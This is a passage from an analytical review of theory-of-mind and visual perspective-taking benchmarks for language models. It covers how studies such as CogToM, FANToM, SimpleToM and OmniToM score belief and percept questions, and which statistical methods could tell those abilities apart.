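Models did far better on ordinary false-belief questions. These belong to the 28 tasks that earlier benchmarks had used, where accuracy on individual questions clusters between 90% and 100%. Accuracy was about 15 points lower on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks.

### What the percept questions ask

The category has 500 questions from two tasks. One question from the first task describes a die on a table with pictures instead of dots. The sun replaces the one, the snowflake replaces the six, and opposite faces add up to seven. You see the sun, and Zhang Qiang is standing opposite you. The model has to say that he sees the snowflake. The question resembles Flavell's card with a dog on one side and a cat on the other, but is harder, mainly because it adds arithmetic.

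The second task has 300 questions about a square table with an object at each corner. In one example, you see a pencil and a mouse in the near row and a water bottle and an apple in the far row. Xiao Zhou stands on the left side of the table. From there, the near row is the bottle and the pencil, and the far row is the apple and the mouse. To answer correctly, a model has to rotate the whole arrangement by 90 degrees.

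Models that scored below 25% were probably drawn to particular wrong answers. Guessing would not explain such a low score, and neither would a habit of choosing the same letter, because the researchers asked each question five times with the options in different positions. In the table example, the four options are the views from the four sides, including the model's own. A model that always chose its own view would score zero. A model that turned the table the wrong way would mix up the views from the left and right sides, and would get both wrong every time. The first model never adopts Xiao Zhou's view and the second makes a geometric mistake in working it out, but the category score does not distinguish these errors.

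The table questions are also all variations on five examples. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to expand most tasks from a few examples, but it could not produce usable table questions, so they swapped new objects into the examples instead. A model that misreads one arrangement will probably misread every copy of it, which could easily lower a score from 25% to 20%.

Tong and colleagues contrast these scores with 100% agreement among the people who checked the questions, but in their appendix they give 93.6% for the category and explain that the table questions did not go through the usual checking stages. The models also had to answer with a letter and no reasoning, whereas many people would want to draw a sketch. The 20% score is therefore good evidence that these models could not rotate a described table in one step, but weak evidence about whether they understood that Xiao Zhou had a different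 view.

Geometry is less likely to explain another result. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on a task about how seeing affects what people know and do, but 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children usually master later.

### When a 6 looks like a 9

Varying the angle helps separate a failure to adopt a view from a failure to rotate a scene. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, testing four OpenAI models that accept images: GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), and o3 and o4-mini (both April 2025). The last two reason at length before answering.

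In the rotating-figure task, the researchers showed the model a room from above, with a person in the middle and a number or letter on the floor. A 6 in the model's view may be a 9 to the person. The researchers turned the person through a full circle. At 0 degrees the person sees the symbol the same way up as in the model's view, and at 180 degrees the person sees it upside down. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the researchers asked which symbol the person could see.

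| Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 28 | 34 | 54 |
| o4-mini | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| o3 | 60 | 37 | 33 | 72 |

GPT-4o-mini apparently reported the symbol as it saw it instead of adopting the other view. This works when the two views nearly match and fails when they are opposite, which fits the steady fall in its scores.

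o3 seems to have a different problem. When the views were opposite, its own view would have given the wrong answer, yet it was right 72% of the time. It did worst when the person was facing roughly sideways. Prunty and colleagues suspect that o3 and o4-mini turn a 6 into a 9, and swap left and right, whenever someone faces the other way. This shortcut doesn't help with a quarter turn. Adults are accurate at all angles, but take longer the further they have to turn.

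GPT-4o did badly even when the views nearly matched. It named upright symbols correctly 91% of the time when asked only what was in the image, so it may have flipped symbols that did not need flipping.

Some of the errors probably come from misreading the picture. Even with an arrow showing where the person was looking, o3 correctly named the colour of the wall in front of the person only 72% of the time. It also made errors on the Level 1 question of whether the person could see the symbol at all, but its score stayed between 75% and 79% at every angle. One would expect a steady score if Level 1 does not require rotation.

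In the hardest version, the person could see two symbols, and the model had to name the one on the person's left or right. All four models got at least 75% right when the views nearly matched. When the views were opposite, o3 fell to 31%, o4-mini to 28% and the other two to 2%.

### Objects that the director cannot see

Many trials in Prunty and colleagues' second test, the director task, don't require rotation. A grid of shelves stands between the model and a person called the director, who asks for objects. Some compartments have solid backs, which hide their contents from the director. If he asks for the smallest star and that star is hidden from him, he must mean the smallest one he can see. Boaz Keysar and his colleagues used the task in 2003 to show that adults, too, often fail to use what they know about another person's view.

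The researchers also wrote each grid out as text, stating the size of each object and marking every hidden compartment as blocked, so the models did not have to recognise anything in a picture. In the text version, the four models were right on average 95% of the time when no hidden object fitted the request, but 42% when one did. With pictures, the figures were 74% and 29%. Poor vision made the task harder, but it does not explain why accuracy dropped when a hidden object fitted the request.

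Prunty and colleagues count this as Level 2 perspective-taking because the model has to set aside its own view. By Flavell's definition it is closer to Level 1, since the model has to judge whether the director can see the star, and the star looks much the same to both of them. A list of the objects the director can see would be enough to choose correctly.

The results for o3 are the most useful because they separate two skills that a single "perspective" score would combine. o3's accuracy across both versions fell from 98% to 59% when an object hidden from the director fitted the request. But when nothing relevant was hidden and the director asked for, say, the leftmost object from his own point of view, o3 was right more than 96% of the time, while the other three models often used their own left and right. So o3 could reverse left and right for someone standing opposite, but it still chose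 objects that person could not see.

The mental files explanation of three-year-olds' mistakes about Max may apply here too. "The smallest star" fits an object in the model's input, and nothing in the wording points to the director's view. Experimenters could test this by having the director add a detail that is true only of the object he can see. If models then chose correctly, the difficulty would be more in noticing when the director's view matters than in working out what he can see.

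### Choosing the same word as a partner

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use another player's view to coordinate with them. In its game, EAST, two copies of one model each get a job and the same list of four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. The game calls for a Schelling point, a choice that stands out to both players and that each can expect the other to make.

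In one game, one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If each knows the other's job, both should choose "stitches", which suits both jobs. If the tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, "scalpel" is the better choice. If neither knows the other's job, both should choose "bicycle", which relates to neither job. The prompts always tell both players who knows what.

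Rocca and her colleagues at Google ran 1,260 games with 14 models. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo (both July 2024), Qwen 2.5 7B (September 2024), DeepSeek-R1 14B (January 2025), four sizes of Gemma 3 (March 2025), and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four sizes of Gemma 4 (all 2026). The table shows how often the players agreed on the expected word.

| Who knows whose job | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
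|---|---|---|---|
| Both know both jobs | "stitches" | Near 100% | Below 50% |
| Only the tailor knows the partner's job | "scalpel" | Near 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither knows the partner's job | "bicycle" | Struggled without a prompt to consider the other player's knowledge | 10–30% with that prompt, rarely without it |

Most models did better than chance in the first two conditions, since two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word in only one game out of 16. The percentages are rough, though, because each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt.

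The game comes closer to perspective coordination than the questions about tables and symbols. Both players look at the same four words, and the tailor has to consider how the list looks to a surgeon who doesn't know that a tailor is playing. The surgeon should also consider what the tailor knows about the surgeon, which resembles Selman's level 2. But a player can get the right answer in all three conditions by choosing the word that suits exactly the jobs both players know about. This requires keeping track of who knows which job, but no further understanding of how the list looks to anyone. The game also involves ignorance but no false beliefs, so it can't show whether a model relates a mistaken view to the facts.

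Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because it wrote the games, so its associations between words and jobs were likely to match the expected answers. Some of those answers are also debatable. In one game, a marine biologist and a mathematics teacher choose from "coral", "algebra", "school" and "bread". If neither knows the other's job, it is hard to see why "bread" should stand out more than "school". Two players who both said "school" would win the game, but the researchers would not count it as a success.

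### What models represent about their own knowledge

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing. In games where only one player knew the other's job, unsuccessful models mostly ignored or misstated what the other player knew, and seldom misstated what they knew themselves.

When neither player knew the other's job, the most common mistake was to choose the word that fit one's own job. A tailor would choose "fabric", for example, although the partner had no way of knowing that the other player was a tailor. A model that makes this mistake can use the information about its own job but does not treat it as private.

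This matters for false-belief attribution in Wimmer and Perner's sense, because a model can compare Max's view with its own only if it treats its own as a view too. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers have not yet measured how well Gemini's judgements agree with people's, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice. In a better test, a model would learn some facts in private and others together with a partner, then say which facts it knew, which the partner knew, and which each knew the other knew.

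### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Rocca and colleagues also found many cases in which a model correctly stated what both players knew but still chose badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had described a similar gap in *Position*. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two a knowing-doing gap.

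Riemer and his colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored one point and a loss scored minus one, so always playing the winning move would average one point per round, and playing at random would average zero. Llama 2 70B (July 2023) predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time but averaged only about 0.03 points. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have averaged 0.95. Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) predicted just as well and averaged about 0.46 points.

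These models are old, and Riemer and colleagues report that Llama 3 did better. The result still matters for interpreting tests. If a person knows that rock is coming, we can usually expect them to stop playing scissors, but we could not assume that these models would act on a correct prediction.

Functional success is not evidence of perspective-taking either. The researchers also tested a simple program that counted the opponent's past moves and learned which replies won. It averaged about 0.92 points, more than any of the language models in that experiment, without representing how the game looked to its opponent. A test of adaptation can show that a model uses its information about a partner only if the test is too hard to pass by counting moves.

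### Who heard what in a conversation

*FANToM* (2023) tests whether models can consistently track what several people know. People join and leave a conversation, so some of them miss information. The model then answers different types of questions about the same missed information, including what a given person believes, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly.

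In 2023, the best model on this score was GPT-4, with 12.3%, while people scored 87.5%. Lukas Frei repeated the test in 2026 with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all released that year. All four scored above 60%, with GPT-5.5 highest at 67.4%.

The models did better when choosing between two descriptions of a person's belief than when listing everyone who knew something. Both tasks depend on who was present, so a model with one stable record of the conversation should do about equally well on them, as people do. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 treated a man who joined late as if he had heard an earlier story about volunteering in Ecuador. *OmniToM* tests such records more directly by having models reconstruct who believes what.

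The comparison with people is approximate because the human score comes from the original study, while Frei used 174 of that study's 870 question sets and a different marking method. At least one question also has a doubtful answer. A man greets a woman called Nina as "Elena", the name of someone who heard him describe a family tradition, and the answer marked correct is that he thinks Nina has not heard about it. If he has mistaken her for Elena, he would think she has heard about it, so the opposite answer arguably reflects his view better.

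### Whether newer models have closed the gap

None of these studies includes a model released after the middle of 2026, and the lowest scores come from even older models. The newest models in CogToM's percept results date from late 2025, and those in the director task date from April 2025. These low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now. The gap between models and people had narrowed considerably by mid-2026, at least in conversations and word games. On FANToM, the best model trailed people by about 75 points in 2023 and about 20 in 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had little trouble with two of the three conditions in EAST. It is unknown whether the gap has closed for visual perspective.

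Rerunning the visual tests would answer that, provided the models could reason before answering and the table questions came from more than five examples. Like the turtle task, CogToM's percept questions and the rotating-figure task require only one view at a time, so it would be worth adding a follow-up question about how the views fit together. For example, once a model has said that the person in the room sees a 9, an experimenter could ask where the person would have to stand to see a 6.

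## Scoring belief and perspective as separate categories

On CogToM, models did far better on false-belief questions than on questions in the "percept" category. Unless the two categories measure separate abilities, this gap doesn't show that models can attribute beliefs without taking perspectives. Benchmark authors often take such categories from a review of tests for young children, and the reviewers sorted those tests by topic.

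### Seven kinds of test

Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, found 220 theory-of-mind tests that researchers had used with children under six, drawn from 830 studies. They sorted 195 of the tests into seven kinds: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what someone sees or hears), knowledge, beliefs, and non-literal communication such as jokes and white lies. The other 25 covered several kinds at once. They called this classification Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS).

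The "beliefs" group has 49 tests, including the stories of Max and Sally. The "percepts" group has 26, most of them about what another person can see or how a scene looks from another position.

The reviewers mainly wanted to organise a large amount of material. When a test involved more than one kind of understanding, they filed it "for practical reasons" under the kind that seemed to fit best. In one test, Ella the elephant sees a can of her favourite drink and does not know that someone has replaced the contents, and the child has to say how she feels. The child needs to understand a desire, a belief and an emotion, but the reviewers filed the test under belief.

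The appearance-reality test shows why the choice of category matters. A child sees an object that looks like one thing but is really another, and has to say both what it looks like and what it is. Beaudoin and colleagues put this test under beliefs, because someone could be wrong about what the object is. They could also have put it under perspectives, because the child has to think of one object in two ways. That would have changed the correlation between the two groups of tests, even if every child's answers stayed the same.

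Sorting arithmetic problems into those about money and those about trains does not show that pupils have a separate ability for each. To find that out, a teacher would have to see which problems the same pupils tend to get right, using a statistical method such as factor analysis. Beaudoin and colleagues found analyses of this kind for only 10 of the 220 tests, and none of those 10 were in the belief or percept groups.

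Researchers who study language models adopted the list anyway. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, use it to compare benchmarks and report that ToMBench covers every category except percepts. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* sorts about 40 benchmarks in the same way, with separate columns for beliefs and percepts. It marks ToMi, a set of stories about moved objects, only under beliefs, and Percept-ToMi, which adds information about what each character perceived, under both. Yet in both versions, a model has to work out who saw the object move before it can infer what anyone believes.

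The word "percept" also covers different skills. In Percept-ToMi it means identifying who witnessed an event, which is close to Level 1 perspective-taking, whereas most of CogToM's percept questions require mental rotation.

### A definition of perspective that includes belief

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, July 2026) has a much broader list, with 91 skills in 14 domains, from memory to moral reasoning. The six theory-of-mind skills match the kinds in ATOMS, except that non-literal communication is missing. One of the six is "perspective taking and percepts", which Fang and colleagues define as understanding another person's "viewpoint or mental state".

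A belief is a mental state, so under this definition of perspective-taking, anyone who understands Max's belief has taken his perspective. The definition of the belief skill overlaps with this because it mentions "divergent viewpoints". Asking where Max will look therefore tests both skills. It also tests the knowledge skill, which covers what others "know or believe".

With these definitions, no experiment could show that a model understands beliefs but not perspectives. A model that answered every question about Max correctly but failed every question about tables would still count as taking perspectives.

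Fang and colleagues used their list to label 15,934 papers about language models from four conferences. Of the 114 papers that directly studied theory of mind, 94 received the perspective label and 75 the belief label, so at least 55 received both. Some of these papers surely studied both, but the definitions make it hard to tell how many. Three language models chose the labels, and the researchers pooled the models' skill labels, which probably increased the overlap. Two experts checked a sample of 50 papers, but only the broad domain labels.

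The overlap does little harm when the list is used to find neglected topics, as Fang and colleagues used it. They also say that one task may require several abilities. The overlap would do more harm if a benchmark scored the two labels separately and someone treated the difference between the scores as a difference between two abilities.

### One hundred stories with two questions each

Suppose a researcher writes 100 stories like the following. Ines leaves her teapot in the kitchen and goes out, and her brother carries it to the study. She eventually finds it on the desk, with its spout pointing towards the window opposite her. The belief question asks where Ines will look for the teapot when she comes home. The perspective question asks which side of the teapot faces her when she finds it. A language model gives these results:

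| | Perspective right | Perspective wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief right | 38 | 42 | 80 |
| Belief wrong | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose a benchmark asks one belief question and one perspective question about each story, and a model scores 80% on belief and 40% on perspective. The model could have answered both questions correctly in anywhere from 20% to 40% of the stories, and the two scores alone don't show the exact figure.

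According to the full table, the model answered the perspective question correctly in 40 stories and the belief question correctly in 80. It answered both correctly in 38 stories, which is 95% of those with a correct perspective answer but only 47.5% of those with a correct belief answer.

The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no results, combines all four cells:

φ = (38 × 18 − 42 × 2) / √(80 × 20 × 40 × 60) = 600 / 1,960 ≈ 0.31

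Phi is the same in both directions, so it does not show the difference between 0.95 and 0.475. It also depends on how hard the questions are. With totals of 80 and 40, phi could not be higher than 0.41, even if the model never got a perspective question right without also getting the belief question right.

If attributing a false belief presupposes perspective coordination, and each question measures what its name suggests, the model should almost never get only the belief question right. That cell should be nearly empty, but it contains 42 stories. The results look more like what we would expect if the perspective question required everything the belief question does and something else besides. Before concluding that the model attributes beliefs without coordinating perspectives, though, the researcher would have to rule out several other explanations:

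- The perspective question may be hard for a reason of its own. The model may know that Ines sees the teapot differently but be unable to work out which side faces her.
- The belief question may be too easy. A model can answer it from a record of where Ines last saw the teapot.
- Some of the right answers may be lucky. If the model knew the answer to 60 belief questions and guessed between two rooms for the other 40, it would score about 80. Even if all 20 lucky answers were among the 42, there would be 22 left to explain.
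- The model may have made careless mistakes, such as misreading where the window is.
- The two questions may involve different perspectives. Perner's argument is about relating Ines's view of where the teapot is to its real location. It does not imply that she, or anyone who understands her mistake, can work out which side of it she will see.

The last explanation suggests a better perspective question, one that requires relating two views but no mental rotation. For example, Ines says on the phone that the teapot is in the kitchen, her brother says it is in the study, and the model is asked whether they mean the same teapot and who is right. If the model still often got only the belief question right, and also passed versions in which Ines watched her brother move the teapot, the case for separating the two abilities would be much stronger.

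### Why scores rise together across models

Researchers can also check across many models whether those with high belief scores have high perspective scores. They usually will, because models trained on more text with more computing power tend to do better at nearly everything. Age similarly raises the correlations between children's scores.

In *OmniToM*, ten models labelled beliefs from short stories by whether each belief is true and who has access to the information. Across the ten models, accuracy on these two labels correlates at 0.86. But two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, did much worse than the others on both labels, and without them the correlation is −0.16. The figure of 0.86 therefore comes almost entirely from the gap between these two models and the rest. The lower figure does not show that the two labels require unrelated skills, because the other eight models differ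 by less than five points on the truth label, which leaves little variation to correlate.

Researchers can correct for general ability in the same way as for age, with a partial correlation. Let B be the models' belief scores, P their perspective scores, and G their scores on some test of general ability. The correlation between B and P with G held constant is:

r(BP, given G) = [r(BP) − r(BG) × r(PG)] / √([1 − r(BG)²] × [1 − r(PG)²])

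Suppose belief and perspective scores correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with general ability. Controlling for general ability reduces the correlation between them to (0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.28. The original correlation of 0.80 is therefore only weak evidence that the two scores reflect a shared ability beyond general ability.

The corrected figure is uncertain. CogToM tested 22 models, and with that many, a partial correlation of 0.28 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.64. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent, although many come from the same few companies and were trained on much of the same text.

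The result also depends on how well the researchers measure general ability. If their test is unreliable, so that each score correlates with it at only 0.70, the same formula gives 0.61 instead of 0.28. If their test includes questions about people's beliefs, controlling for it may remove some of what they are looking for.

Beaudoin and colleagues note that researchers increasingly recommend control tasks, and they give a false-sign task as an example for the story of Max. That task would be a bad control here because, on Perner's account, correcting for it could remove the ability that belief and perspective questions share. Memory questions about the same stories would be safer.

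### Four ways to score the answers

The simplest summary of the model's results on the 100 stories is its total score, 60% (120 right answers out of 200). A model that scored 60% on each question would have the same total but quite different strengths.

Separate scores of 80% and 40% distinguish these two models. But the scores do not record which belief answers go with which perspective answers, so they cannot show whether one ability depends on the other.

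A third method is to count an answer only if the model also correctly answers the questions it depends on. For the belief question, these could be memory and fact questions like those Priewasser and colleagues asked children about Max. ToMi has a stricter version, which Chen and colleagues call "story accuracy". Like FANToM's strictest score, it requires a right answer to every question about a story. By this standard, the model with the 100 stories would score 38%.

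Conditional scores work well when everyone agrees on which ability depends on the other, but this is disputed for belief and perspective. A researcher who assumed that belief depends on perspective would score belief only on the 40 stories with a correct perspective answer, and would report 95%. This would leave out the other 60 stories, including all 42 that seem to contradict the assumption.

The fourth method allows a question to require several skills at once. Psychometricians, who study mental tests, call models of this kind diagnostic classification models. The researcher first makes a table of the skills that each question needs:

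| Question | Tracking what Ines saw | Relating her view to the facts | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will she look? | Needed | In dispute | Not needed |
| Is she right about where the teapot is? | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Which side of it faces her? | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The researcher can then fill in the disputed cell both ways and see which version predicts the answers better. Suppose a language model can track what Ines saw but cannot relate her view to the facts. Suppose it also gets 1 in 20 questions wrong when it has the skills they require, and guesses right half the time when it doesn't. If the first question requires relating her view to the facts, the model should get about 50% of questions of that type right. Otherwise, it should get about 95% right.

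This is the only one of the four methods that directly tests whether false-belief attribution depends on coordination, but it works only if some language models in the study have one of the first two skills without the other. Otherwise, the two versions of the table make the same predictions, and adding more stories will not help. The method also usually assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, whereas models often answer one story correctly and fail a reworded version.

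### Several questions about one can of crisps

Some benchmarks already include questions about several steps of the same story. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and each approved by three human reviewers. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and must judge whether this was reasonable. The current version of the paper covers models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these models. Guessing would give 50%.

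| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 79.0 |

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same average score, but GPT-4 was much better at predicting what Mary would do. Llama was much better at judging her behavior, though its accuracy was not much above chance.

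Gu and colleagues also recorded the first question that a model got wrong in each story. This shows how often a model correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould but still predicted that she would report it. For GPT-5, this can be estimated closely from the totals alone. It answered the awareness question correctly so often that its score for behaviour in those stories must be between 64% and 65%. Wrong answers about awareness therefore explain almost none of its mistakes about behaviour.

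The awareness scores may still overstate what the models understand. In every story the main character is unaware of the problem, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would score very well. This may be how Llama 3.2 1B got 91.8% while a version three times its size got 62.1%. Similarly, the right answer to the third question is always that the action was reasonable, so a tendency to call actions unreasonable when food is mouldy could explain GPT-4o's 15.3%. The stories need a true-belief control, in which Mary opens the can and sees the mould before she walks to the cashier.

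In a more informative experiment, the researchers reminded each model of its answer to the awareness question by including both the question and the answer in the prompt. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and its judgement score from 15.3% to 42.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. The models apparently had information about what Mary knew but often did not use it without a reminder. This resembles the mental files explanation of why three-year-olds fail the Max task.

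### Writing down who believes what

*OmniToM* tests more of the steps, using 895 stories from ToMBench. In the first stage, a model lists the facts of a story and what each character believes. In the second, it receives 22,343 facts and beliefs from the stories and gives each one seven labels based on ATOMS.

The first stage can reveal mistakes that an ordinary question does not expose. In one of the paper's examples, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly predicts that Bob will look in the box, but it gets wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob did not see the move, so he should still think Alice believes the ball is in the box.

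Models that are good at listing beliefs are not always good at answering questions. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs but last on ToMBench's questions about the same stories. The exact listing scores are less reliable than the ranking because they depend on which model judges whether each belief matches the reference list. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points but changed the ranking little.

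Two of the labels, access and truth, come close to the distinction between belief tracking and perspective coordination. A model has to track what people have seen and heard to identify who has access to a piece of information, and it has to compare a belief with the facts to identify whether the belief is true. On the false-belief stories, GPT-5 was right about truth 89.8% of the time and about access 58.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.5% on truth and 71.6% on access. If these models could track what people know but not compare it with the facts, we would expect higher scores on access than on truth.

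The truth scores are a poor measure of false-belief attribution. Only 788 of the 22,343 items are false, or about 3.5%, and across all the stories a model that called everything true would score about 79%. A separate score for false beliefs, with an equal number of true beliefs for comparison, would be more useful. The access scores have a different problem. Each label describes how information is distributed among all the characters, so a model may correctly identify what Bob saw but still differ from the reference label on whether the fact is "shared" or "public". Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supplied the reference labels. It agreed with human labels 94.4% of the time, but the researchers measured this on only 21 stories.

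### Separate scores as diagnosis

Separate scores for belief and perspective can be useful even if one ability turns out to depend on the other. A driving examiner, for example, marks hill starts and parking separately, although both require clutch control. Learners can use the marks to decide what to practise, but separate marks don't prove that the two tasks rely on separate abilities.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) show in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* that a total score can hide large differences between categories. They gave the stories about Mary and others like her to three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Llama scored 51.5% overall, but 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. When they added a related question and its answer to the prompt, Llama's total rose to 59.8% and its behaviour score to 66.0%, but its judgement score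 fell to 14.0%.

The separate scores also help in choosing a remedy. Reminding Llama what the character knew raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Briefly training the model on an answered question before each test raised it to only 37.1%, and doing both raised it to 69.7%. To improve the model, it therefore makes sense to start with how it uses information it already has. Saxena and colleagues add that a mistake that persists after all their remedies does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

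Results from one benchmark may not apply to another. On a benchmark about how people's states of mind change over time, Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.3 points *better* on questions that were supposed to require applying an understanding of mental states than on those that only required recognising them. Results can differ even on the same stories. For Llama 3.1 8B, Saxena and colleagues report 26.2% on judgement, while Gu and colleagues report 54.6%. This may be because a category score depends on the method of asking as well as the model. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, whereas Gu and colleagues had models write an answer.

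Benchmark authors can keep the advantages of separate scores and avoid most of the confusion by naming each score after what its questions ask. "Predicts where a mistaken person will look" and "works out how a table looks from another side" are clumsier names than "belief" and "percept", but readers wouldn't mistake them for a complete division of theory of mind. Fang and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluations state which skills they target and use follow-up questions to find out whether a failure comes from the target skill or a supporting one. Publishing a model's answer to every question would also help, because readers can't tell from scores of 80% and 40% that the model got only the belief question right in 42 stories.
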